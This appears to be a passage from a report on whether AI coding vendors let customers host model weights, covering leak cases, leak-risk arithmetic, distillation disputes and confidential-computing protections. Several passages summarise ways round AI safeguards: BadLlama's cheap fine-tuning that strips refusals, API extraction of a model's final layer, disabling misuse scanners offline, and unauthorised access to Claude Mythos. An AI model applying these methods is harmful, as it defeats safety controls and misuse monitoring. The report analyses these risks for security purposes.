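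It is unclear whether Tabnine still sells its coding assistant to new customers. Tricentis did not address this in its announcement, and CTech reported only that existing customers will continue to get support. DevTools Review's October survey found that Cody was the only self-hosted product still on sale, which implies that Tabnine has closed to new buyers. However, Real Python's *Tabnine*, which mentions the acquisition, describes the product as still on sale, either hosted or as a private installation. A company considering Tabnine should get written answers from Tricentis on whether it accepts new customers and how long it will maintain the assistant.

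### GitHub lets customers bring a model

GitHub began in the opposite position, with a very large hosted business that an on-premises product could displace. It ran Copilot only as a cloud service for years, even though many of its customers kept their repositories on their own servers.

In April 2026, GitHub opened its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, to other models. *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models* describes the setup (BYOK, or "bring your own key", is GitHub's term for bringing your own model). The developer sets a few variables that point the program to the model, which can be on an Anthropic or Microsoft account or on a local server running software such as vLLM. The model must be able to call tools, and GitHub recommends one that can handle at least 128,000 tokens. With Laguna S 2.1, a session of that length would need about 3.2 GB of cache.

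An additional setting stops the program from contacting GitHub's servers and turns off all telemetry. If the connection to the customer's model is misconfigured, the program shows an error and never switches to a model hosted by GitHub. This matters to a company that must keep its code in-house, because an automatic fallback would send that code to GitHub whenever an administrator misconfigured the connection.

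GitHub then made this easier for companies to manage by letting administrators add outside models to every developer's menu, as *Copilot CLI supports enterprise bring your own key (BYOK) models* (2026) announced in June. The same month, GitHub (2026) brought the feature to the Copilot desktop app, promoting it as a way to keep existing billing, send traffic through the company's own cloud account, and use a frontier model for difficult work with a local model to carry it out.

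In September, GitHub added an air-gapped version for Enterprise Server customers. An administrator connects a model once, and developers then use Copilot CLI with their ordinary company logins. GitHub released this as a technical preview that may change, so it is too early for a company to build its development process around it.

Visual Studio Code lets customers use their own models for chat and agents but not for inline suggestions (code completion), according to Microsoft's documentation page *AI language models in VS Code*.

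| Copilot feature | Works with the customer's own model | Works offline |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line agent | Yes | Yes, with a local model |
| Chat and agents in VS Code | Yes | Yes, with a local model |
| Desktop app | Yes, in public preview | Requires a GitHub login |
| Inline code completion | No | No |
| Semantic code search | No | No |

GitHub may have a technical reason for not letting customers use their own models for completion. Its completion model and editor plug-in share a special format for prompts and edits, and an ordinary model would probably do badly with it. GitHub also includes completion in every paid seat, so it is one of the few things that a customer with its own model still has to buy from GitHub. Model size is unlikely to be the reason, since completion needs less hardware than any other feature, and fear of theft cannot be, since the customer would be using its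 own weights. A company that needs completion on its own machines can install another plug-in, since VS Code lets extensions supply their own suggestions.

GitHub lets customers use their own models in its desktop app and command-line tool instead of paying for its hosted models. According to GitHub, the app then requires a GitHub account but no Copilot plan, and the command-line tool requires neither. This may make sense for GitHub because it doesn't own most of the models it sells. It charges for Claude at Anthropic's published rates, so its profit on a request to Claude is probably limited to whatever discount Anthropic gives it. If a customer brings its own Anthropic account, GitHub loses that margin but keeps a user. The developer may later sign in for features such as code search, and the company's repositories probably stay on GitHub.

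Customers depend on GitHub for the harness even when they own the model. For instance, VS Code's older "Local" harness lets developers use their own models without signing in, but Microsoft will remove it in February 2027, so a company with a model on its own server could have to change how its developers reach it. The replacement harness supports customers' models only as an experimental feature.

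### IBM sells Bob without a model

IBM released the self-hosted version of Bob, its coding agent, on 30 September 2026. The customer has to obtain the model, according to *IBM Bob expands to self-hosted environments for sensitive and mission-critical enterprise software* (Mishra and Sundaresan, 2026). IBM supplies the editor, a command-line tool and the agent's harness.

IBM supports the open-weight model families Nemotron, from NVIDIA, and Laguna, from Poolside, on the customer's own machines. To use Claude, Gemini or GPT, the customer has to connect to an outside service through an approved private link. A customer can use both, as in IBM's example of a bank that runs a model on-premises for work on its core banking software and uses an outside model for a less sensitive project. Developers see the same product in both cases, although the quality of its work may differ.

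IBM therefore avoids most of the costs in the vendor's calculation. It has no weights to protect and doesn't pay for the GPUs. It still has to test Bob with each supported model, which is presumably why it supports only a few. Customers who already have a licence for a supported model can use it with Bob, so IBM doesn't have to persuade them to pay for a model twice.

IBM also sells add-ons for modernising Java programs and software on IBM i and IBM Z, its business computers and mainframes. These systems often hold decades of business rules that few current employees understand, and many of the banks and governments that own them are reluctant to send the code elsewhere. A better general-purpose model from a rival would help IBM here, because customers could connect it to Bob.

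Poolside gives away weights that make products like Bob usable on a closed network, so it has to earn its money elsewhere.

### Small models that vendors do ship

GitHub and IBM now let customers run an agent's harness on their own networks, and Tricentis advertises the same for Tabnine's context engine. Codeium, by contrast, kept its agents off customers' machines. None of the four lets customers host the strongest closed models, though GitHub and its parent, Microsoft, have begun to ship some of their own models.

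One is the password-detection model planned for Enterprise Server 3.23. It uses the surrounding code to estimate whether a piece of text is likely to be a password or key, including passwords with no recognisable format. It doesn't write code or prose. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code*, identifies the underlying model as ModernBERT, a small, openly published model. GitHub presumably intends it to run on the customer's server, since many of these servers have no outside connection, but its announcement doesn't say so explicitly.

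GitHub would lose little if someone copied this model. A competitor can already download ModernBERT and would gain only GitHub's additional training. The worst use of a stolen copy might be to test which passwords it misses. Customers who have bought GitHub's security products get these alerts at no extra charge, in the cloud or on their own servers. GitHub will charge by usage for some newer checks, including one that looks for passwords as a developer uploads code. It has announced that check only for its cloud plans, even though the model is cheap to run and poses little risk if copied.

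The more surprising case is MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a coding model that can run an agent. Microsoft trained it itself and now lets Copilot users download it. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) lists 138 billion parameters, of which 5 billion are active for each token. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 276 GB. *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) describes how Microsoft reduced them to 53 GB, an average of about 3 bits per parameter, by storing different parts at different precisions.

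Microsoft designed this version for RTX Spark PCs, Windows machines with an NVIDIA chip and 128 GB of memory shared by the processor and GPU. With 120,000 tokens of input, the model generated a median of 51 tokens a second. That is slow for completion but reasonable for an agent, since the 247-token output of a typical Copilot agent call would take about five seconds, not counting the time to read the prompt.

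Microsoft's model card puts MAI-Code-1.1-Flash under the ordinary GitHub and Microsoft product terms, so it is not an open-weight model in the usual sense. The card gives the intended use as commercial use within GitHub Copilot. It dates from August 2026, before the local version came out, and allows for different terms in later uses of the model. VS Code shows a licence before the download, and a company should read it before relying on the August terms. The card does not give customers permission to move the model to their own server and use it with another harness.

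Little seems to stop a user from copying the weights. VS Code downloads a 52.8 GB file from Microsoft's Azure model registry into a folder in the user's home directory. It then loads the file with llama.cpp, a free program for running models locally, which the user must install separately. VS Code's documentation describes a check that the files are intact but mentions no encryption. *Using GitHub Copilot with a (free) local LLM* (mniehaus, 2026) describes setting up the model in the Copilot app with a standard copy of llama.cpp from Windows' package manager. Because llama.cpp is open source, a user could modify it to save the weights even if Microsoft encrypted the file on disk.

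Microsoft appears to accept this because a copy would not be worth much to a rival. GitHub (2026) introduced the model in August as a "small-tier" model, at a list price 73% below its predecessor's. In Microsoft's own tests, it solved 72.6% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. That was slightly more than two small, cheap models from other companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 (69.8%) and GPT-5.4 mini (69.2%). Downloaders also get a heavily quantised copy, which is probably less accurate than the original and harder to develop further.

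The model was also about to be replaced. On 17 November, less than two weeks after Vijayan's post, GitHub (2026) added MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash to Copilot and described the larger one as suitable for complex work across a whole repository. VS Code's documentation still lists only the older model for use on the developer's device.

Privacy does not seem to have been the main reason for the release. Developers have to sign in to GitHub to use the local model, and Copilot can choose between it and cloud models for each request (Jaloza, 2026, *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot*). If the local model cannot respond, automatic selection falls back to the cloud, whereas Copilot CLI does not fall back when a customer's own model fails. A developer who wants to keep code on the machine therefore has to pick the local model directly.

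Cost is a better explanation. Requests to the local model use no AI Credits, so developers can let an agent work for hours without worrying about the bill. Microsoft gives up the fees, but it also doesn't have to supply the GPUs. mniehaus recalls trying to buy a Copilot subscription when Microsoft had stopped accepting new customers because of "capacity issues". That is one person's account, but a vendor short of GPUs benefits when models run on customers' laptops. Microsoft also sells Windows and Surface computers, and local agents give customers a reason to buy an expensive one.

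### Why the strongest weights stay behind

The obvious explanation for the pattern is that vendors fear losing their best weights. But several other reasons would produce much the same result.

Ownership of the model weights explains much of how vendors handle on-premises deployment. GitHub and IBM cannot put Claude on a customer's server because Anthropic holds the weights, so their decision to ship only a harness is weak evidence of how they weigh the risk of a leak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide whether customers can host their models, and they would lose much more profit than GitHub by allowing it. If a bank ran Claude on its own machines under a flat licence, Anthropic would lose the bank's metered payments, whether the bank had been buying directly or through Copilot. Anthropic could charge a very high licence fee instead, but it would have to guess how much the bank would use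 the model.

Hardware is a weaker explanation now than it was when Codeium withdrew. Peng and colleagues ran a 753-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, which a large bank can easily afford. The largest closed models may need several times as much hardware, but the biggest customers could still afford it. Hardware can therefore explain why a vendor limits its best model to some customers, but not why it withholds the model from all of them.

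Frequent updates also only partly explain why vendors restrict or withdraw on-premises deployment. A vendor that releases a new model every few months doesn't want to support several old ones in customers' data centres. But it could require customers to upgrade, and many of them would rather use last year's closed model than have no closed model at all.

The need to monitor for misuse is a more serious obstacle, and it would remain even if nobody could copy the weights. Anthropic's safeguards for its most capable models depend on automated systems that scan customers' traffic over time. On an air-gapped network, Anthropic would receive no warnings, and a customer who controlled the machine could switch the scanner off. According to VS Code, local models may lack the safety filters of Copilot's cloud models. That is tolerable for a small coding model but much less so for one that is good at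 finding security flaws.

Closed models that have reached isolated networks help separate fear of leaks from these other reasons. Microsoft's GPT-4 installation for US intelligence agencies ran in a cloud environment that Microsoft operated. Google has offered its Gemini models for customers' own data centres since 2025, using machines with confidential computing. In both cases the vendor accepted the support costs and slower updates, and found a way to be paid without monitoring every request from its own cloud, but did not give the customer a readable copy of the weights. Microsoft was willing to provide one for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which suggests that the decision depends on how valuable the weights are. Fear of leaks probably had little to do with Codeium's withdrawal or Tabnine's sale, but it seems to determine the terms on which a frontier model can leave its developer's control.

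## How model weights leak and what rivals can copy without them

A thief who copies a model's weights can run them with suitable hardware and a free program such as vLLM or llama.cpp, while one who copies the source code of a hosted product such as GitHub still needs its databases, its servers and engineers who understand it. The weights contain nearly everything the developer paid for in training. The 4-bit version of Laguna S 2.1 takes up 72 GB, which fits on a cheap USB drive and takes about ten minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second.

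People copy ordinary software too, but a program can check for a licence each time it starts. Model weights are only numbers, so a vendor has to put any licence check in the program that loads them, and a customer who can read the weights can load them with a different program. Once copies are on strangers' machines, the vendor cannot get them back.

### The Miqu leak

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Someone linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat, and users noticed that it used the same prompt format as the French company Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the connection in a post dated 31 January, which TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked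 a quantised and watermarked version of an old model.

Mistral had built the model quickly, by retraining Meta's open-weight Llama 2, so that it could start working with a few customers. It finished the main training on the day in September 2023 when it released its first public model. The leaked model was therefore about four months old, but in most early user tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had given away, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. In some tests it beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only as a hosted service. These were informal tests in the first few days, and they give little evidence of how well the model wrote code.

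A vendor can watermark model weights by changing some of the numbers very slightly, in a different pattern for each customer. Six yes-or-no changes give 64 patterns, enough to tell 50 customers apart. The vendor can repeat the pattern many times so that part of it survives rounding or further training. It can also train each copy to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. Mistral did not say which method it used.

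Either kind of mark can help a vendor find out whose copy leaked and show that the model is its own. Neither stops anyone from running the file, and the vendor can check only the copies it gets to see. Mensch knew within about three days that the leaker worked for an early-access customer, so the watermark may have revealed the source, though Mistral could also have found out some other way. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user asked whether the leaker had removed the mark by quantising the model. Another answered that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantised, which fits Mensch's description.

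**Mistral's response.** Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not ask Hugging Face to take the model down. A takedown would probably have achieved little by then. When another user asked for the model's removal, in a thread titled *Ethical issue(s)*, others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent, which spreads a file directly between users' computers.

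There is no public evidence that the leak did Mistral much harm. It released a stronger model, Mistral Large, less than four weeks later, and in June 2024 it raised about €600 million from investors at a valuation of nearly €6 billion. Some people who would have paid for Mistral Medium may have run Miqu at home instead, but nobody seems to have counted them. Most businesses would hesitate to build a product on a leaked model that came with no licence. Mistral was also better able than most companies to withstand a leak, because it was already giving away models nearly as good, and the publicity may have helped it. A company that earned all its income from one secret model could have suffered far more.

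### NovelAI and LLaMA

In October 2022, before the Miqu leak, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sold AI tools for writing stories and making pictures, and published its image models days after their launch. Hobbyists mixed the stolen weights into many free models for drawing anime characters. NovelAI stayed in business and later sold newer models.

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to some sites but kept giving researchers access. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. That July, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. A commenter in the Miqu threads credited the leak for this decision, which is possible but unproven. Meta was not selling LLaMA, so it lost no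 sales to the leak.

Only the Miqu leak came from a commercial customer, the kind of leak that on-premises deployment makes possible. One public case is too few to estimate how often customers leak weights, and someone who steals a model to use it secretly has no reason to publish it.

### The chance of a leak

A vendor can still work out how the risk grows with the number of customers. If each of *n* customers has a chance *p* of leaking the weights in a year, and the leaks are independent, then:

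chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 customers and a 1% chance each, the result is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%.

| Customers | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each | 3% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 26.3% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 78.2% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 86.6% | 99.8% |

Leaks may not be independent. Suppose the only danger is a flaw in the vendor's installer, and there is a 1% chance that thieves find it and steal the weights from every customer at once. Each customer then has a 1% chance of leaking, and the chance of at least one leak is also 1%. Since a single leak is enough to put the weights on the internet, the vendor is better off when its customers share a risk than when each has an independent risk of the same size. Leaks by careless or disloyal employees, such as the Miqu leak, are closer to independent.

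A vendor's clean record is weak evidence that its risk of a leak is low. Serving 50 customers for two years without a leak gives a vendor 100 leak-free customer-years. If the true risk were 1% per customer per year, the vendor would still have had a 37% chance of seeing no leaks. Even at 3%, it would have had a 5% chance.

### What a leak costs

A leak can cost the vendor at most the profit the model would still have earned. Suppose a model earns $2 million a month in profit and the vendor will replace it after a year. A leak on the first day puts $24 million at risk, and a leak after nine months puts $6 million at risk. If a leak is equally likely at any time in the year, the average amount at risk is $12 million. If each of 50 customers independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights during the year, the chance of at least one leak is 39.5%, so the expected loss is at most about $4.7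 million.

This is an upper limit, because a leak rarely wipes out all of a model's remaining profit. Most paying customers want support, updates and a licence. If a leak drove away a tenth of them, the expected loss would be about $470,000. A vendor that frequently replaces its models also has less to lose from each leak, which is one reason Mistral could be relaxed about the leak of a model it had already surpassed.

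In the earlier example of a vendor selling licences for 15,000 developers, whether self-hosting is profitable depends heavily on these guesses. The vendor made $560,000 a year before subtracting losses from leaks. If its customers average 300 developers, it has 50 customers. At a 1% yearly risk per customer, self-hosting is profitable only if a leak would cost less than about $1.4 million. If a leak would cost $50 million, the yearly risk per customer must be below about one in 4,400. No vendor can measure a risk that small, so a vendor with very valuable weights has to rely on judgement or technical protection.

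### What a thief gets and what is missing

Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model as much as they like, for any purpose, without paying the vendor. A rival can also fine-tune it, as Hugging Face users did with Miqu after converting its quantised weights back to 16 bits per number. The conversion stored the rounded numbers in a format that training software could use, but it did not restore the precision Mistral had removed by rounding. A vendor that ships only quantised weights therefore still gives away a usable model, though a somewhat worse one than the original.

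Anyone who has the weight files can learn part of the model's design from them, including the number of layers, the size of each layer and the number of experts, if any. They can also run the model to get the exact probability it assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities are more useful for training a new model than the output of a hosted service that returns only text.

Stolen weights do not come with the training data or the methods the developer used to clean that data, generate more of it and decide when to stop training. A rival who has only the weights cannot easily make the next version, so it must steal again or fall behind as the developer improves the original. A stolen code model becomes outdated fairly quickly because libraries change.

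To use a stolen completion model, a thief also needs a harness, the software that builds prompts in the format the model learned. This would slow the thief down only slightly if the vendor had shipped the harness to the customer the weights were stolen from. But a legitimate company selling the stolen model would have to hide where it came from, and any watermark would make that riskier. The most likely buyers of stolen weights are therefore probably people who don't intend to sell the model openly, such as criminals, foreign intelligence services or a rival's research team.

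### Contracts, trade secrets and copyright

A vendor's clearest legal protection is its contract with the customer. The contract can limit which employees can access the weights, require audits and set damages for a leak in advance. A customer such as a large bank can pay those damages and has a reputation to protect. But the contract does not bind strangers who download the leaked file, and the employee who leaked it probably couldn't pay for the harm. Mistral did not publicly name the customer in the Miqu leak, and there is no public sign that it sued.

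Trade-secret law reaches further. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue someone who obtains the secret if they know, or have reason to know, that another person got it improperly. Weights that a vendor ships only under strict confidentiality terms probably qualify. Such a claim would be harder to make if the vendor had described the model as distributed "quite openly", as Mensch did.

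A trade secret can lose its legal protection once it has been widely published. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had republished a program for decrypting DVDs, because the program had already spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. The same reasoning could apply to weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The vendor could still sue the original thief, but might have no trade-secret claim against later users.

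It is unclear whether copyright covers weights. US law requires a human author, and an automated process sets each number in a model. Vendors can answer that people choose the training data, design the model and adjust the process, and that copyright covers compiled programs even though a machine produces the final file. But a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, and weights have no such human-written source. When authors sue AI companies for training on books, the companies also tend to argue that a model holds patterns learned from the books rather than the writing itself, which makes it harder for them to claim the weights as their own creative work.

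A takedown notice can work without settling any of this, because websites often remove a file rather than contest the notice. Meta used such notices after the LLaMA leak. They are most useful for keeping stolen weights off sites that businesses use, but have little effect on torrents.

### Safety and security commitments

AI developers also guard their strongest weights because a thief can remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse some requests, but further training can undo this. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) removed most of the refusals from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while leaving its general abilities largely intact. A hosted vendor can also put separate filters around the model, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy.

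The argument for keeping weights secret to prevent misuse applies mainly to frontier models, which could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. It weakens as rivals catch up, because keeping Claude's weights secret does not stop people from misusing a rival's model. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability.

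When Anthropic introduced its "ASL-3" protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. It also limited how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. At one megabit per second, the 72 GB Laguna file would take almost a week to copy instead of ten minutes, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminals and most insiders, but did not promise that they would stop the most capable governments.

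*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the best-resourced state attackers. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its safety framework to decide how well to protect a model as it becomes more capable. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish how they secure their unreleased weights. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for protection against both outside criminals and insiders.

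A vendor that installs a frontier model in a customer's building would have to trust the customer to keep these promises on its behalf. A bank may have excellent security for protecting money and customer records, but may never have needed to stop its own administrators from copying a large file.

### Extracting part of a model through its API

Keeping the weights in-house doesn't remove every risk, because each answer from a hosted model reveals something about it. Customers use the model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send prompts and receive answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes using this interface to recover one layer of several commercial models.

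The method relies on the last layer of a language model, which multiplies a list of *h* numbers computed by the earlier layers by a large table of weights to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while *h* may be only a few thousand, so the scores can't all vary independently. If *h* were 2, any third list of scores would be a weighted sum of the first two, however long the lists were.

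An attacker can find *h* by sending thousands of different prompts, collecting the list of scores from each, and counting how many lists it takes before every new one is a combination of the old ones. The same calculation recovers the table, except for an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues did this for two small OpenAI models for under $20, and estimated that doing it for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost no more than $2,000. The services returned only a few scores at a time, so the researchers obtained the rest by using a setting that lets customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

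With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size *h* of 4,096, the layer has about 410 million parameters, or 0.4% of a model with 100 billion. A rival could learn about the model's design from this layer but couldn't run the model with it alone. The experiment proved that a vendor can leak weights through an API without noticing, but not that a rival could get all of them this way.

### Distillation

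A rival can gain much more by training on a model's answers. Suppose a company wants its model to fix bugs as well as Claude does. It can give Claude thousands of bugs, save the reasoning steps, tool calls and finished fixes that come back, and train its own model to imitate them. The new model has different weights and may have a different design, but it picks up some of the same skills. Developers do this with their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Vendors' terms usually forbid customers from using outputs this way to build a competing model.

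In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and concentrated on agentic coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. In a later phase of its own campaign, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

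In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba's Qwen laboratory in a letter to US senators. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. Anthropic published larger numbers in September. The table uses figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) and daily averages calculated from them.

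| Company Anthropic named | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

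The totals cover different periods, so they don't rank the companies fairly. At Claude Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million output tokens, 151 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $3.8 million, plus the cost of the input, which is a modest sum for a large company. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions one distillation case that involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models, so the company's strictest safeguards did not keep distillers away completely.

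The US government sided with Anthropic on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory on distillation attacks. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the targets as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. At the end of September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry reported.

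DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusation, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the September advisory as groundless. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a spokesperson called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Both articles appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper.

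Some independent researchers were also sceptical when US officials accused Moonshot of intellectual-property theft over its model Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence of distillation, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

Anthropic has published some grounds for its claims. It attributed the MiniMax campaign using the details of requests and the servers they came from, and found that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. The volumes are also far greater than a company would need to test a competitor's product. Large-scale distillation therefore probably took place, even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation and outsiders cannot check most of the data. It is much less certain how much the distillation helped, because a count of exchanges doesn't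 show how many went into training or how good the resulting model would have been without them.

Vendors can make distillation harder. In October, Anthropic reported early results in which new safeguards reduced both the data distillers could collect and the reasoning tokens they extracted by 90% to 99%. The safeguards also affected ordinary customers, since some developers had to update their software and the filters could block harmless requests, though in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

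### What on-premises deployment adds

A hosted vendor is therefore already exposed to distillation and to whatever its API reveals about the model's design. On-premises deployment adds the risk that someone takes the whole model, and it makes distillation harder to detect. Anthropic could recognise MiniMax's campaign because the requests passed through its own servers. A customer with an air-gapped model could generate millions of answers to train another model, and the vendor would have only a contract to stop it.

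Few on-premises customers have a reason to leak the weights. A vendor can choose to ship them only to banks, hospitals and defence contractors it has vetted, whereas distillers reached Claude through thousands of false accounts. The risk at these customers comes mostly from careless or disloyal employees and from intruders. That added risk may be acceptable for a completion model that a rival could match by training on public code. It is much harder to accept for a frontier model, because a leak would give away all of the model's skills, while distillation copies only some of them.

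Weights kept off customers' machines may still be on another company's, because many vendors rent GPUs or use companies such as Fireworks AI, which runs some of Copilot's requests. Fireworks suffered two breaches in October 2026. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) explains that in the later breach they entered through another company's cloud, where Fireworks kept development machines. An unfinished model is worth less than a finished one, but a vendor comparing hosted with on-premises deployment should still count some risk for the hosted option.

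### Stolen access and stolen files

Someone can also misuse a hosted model without taking its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. A small group on Discord was using it the same day. According to Bloomberg reporting cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was, partly from details of Anthropic's earlier practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training work.

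The group used the model on Anthropic's systems, and there was no report that it copied the weights, although the headline calls this a leak. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. It still had access when the story came out, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

David Lindner, a security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such an incident "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If 40 companies each have a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. If we instead count 2,000 people, each with a chance of only 0.1%, it rises to 86%. The same applies to on-premises weights if many employees can read the file, so a customer should give as few people as possible access to it.

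Anthropic could end the group's access by closing accounts, changing passwords or moving the model, and could check its records to see what the group had done. These steps would limit the harm, though they couldn't undo any already caused. If the group had copied the weights, it could have kept using them for years on its own machines, with the safeguards removed and no records for Anthropic to examine.

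Criminals already steal companies' login keys to hosted models and resell the access, leaving the companies with the bill. Google's security researchers call this "LLMjacking". Greig cites cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before they stopped the losses by revoking the access.

Cursor, a Fireworks customer, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from coding-agent sessions, most of them from 2025. An attacker obtained the key and used it to copy data. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company then deactivated the key, which prevented further downloads but did not affect the data already copied. A few of the records contained passwords or other credentials, which the attacker used to access more of Cursor's tools, as well as archived source code. Cursor could replace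 those credentials once it knew about them, but a vendor whose weights had been in the store could not have made the stolen copy stop working.

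## How a vendor can ship weights without revealing them

A vendor can encrypt its weights before shipping them, so anyone who copies the file gets nothing useful. But a GPU can't run a large model at a practical speed on encrypted numbers, so the customer's machine has to hold readable weights while the model runs. On an ordinary server, an administrator could copy them from memory. With confidential computing, an administrator who reads the protected part of memory finds only encrypted data.

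### From encrypted file to completion

Suppose a bank wants to run a vendor's secret completion model on a server in its own building.

1. The vendor sends the bank the encrypted weights and the inference software. It keeps the decryption key on a key server that it controls.
2. The bank starts the software in a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off part of the server. The processor encrypts this part's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The GPU starts in a confidential mode that stops the rest of the server from reading its memory.
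3. As the software loads, the processor computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU signs a similar report about itself. This proof of what is running is known as attestation.
4. The key server checks the signatures, compares the hash with a list of approved software, and looks for known flaws in the chips' firmware. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It then sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
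5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.
6. A developer's editor sends code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The model writes a completion, and only that text leaves.

Even a tiny change to the software produces a different hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of `hello` begins `2cf24dba` and the hash of `Hello` begins `185f8db3`. If an administrator at the bank adds one line to the inference software to save the weights to disk, the hash no longer matches and the key server withholds the key.

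Attestation proves which software is running but not that the software is safe. If the vendor's engineers leave a remote-support console in the approved version, someone could use it to copy the weights out, and every check would still pass. The vendor therefore has to keep the approved software small and strip out such tools. The bank can't add its own monitoring or switch to a faster inference server unless the vendor approves the new version.

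### What each side has to trust

| | The vendor trusts that | The customer trusts that |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Their designs are sound and their signing keys are secret | The same, if it wants to hide its code from whoever runs the machine |
| Inference software | It has no hole that lets the weights out | It doesn't store code or send it elsewhere |
| Key server | It releases keys only to approved software | It will be available whenever the service restarts |
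| The building | Nobody will tamper with the hardware | Its own staff will protect the hardware |

A customer with its own server can check part of this itself by using a firewall to block the inference software from contacting anything except the key server.

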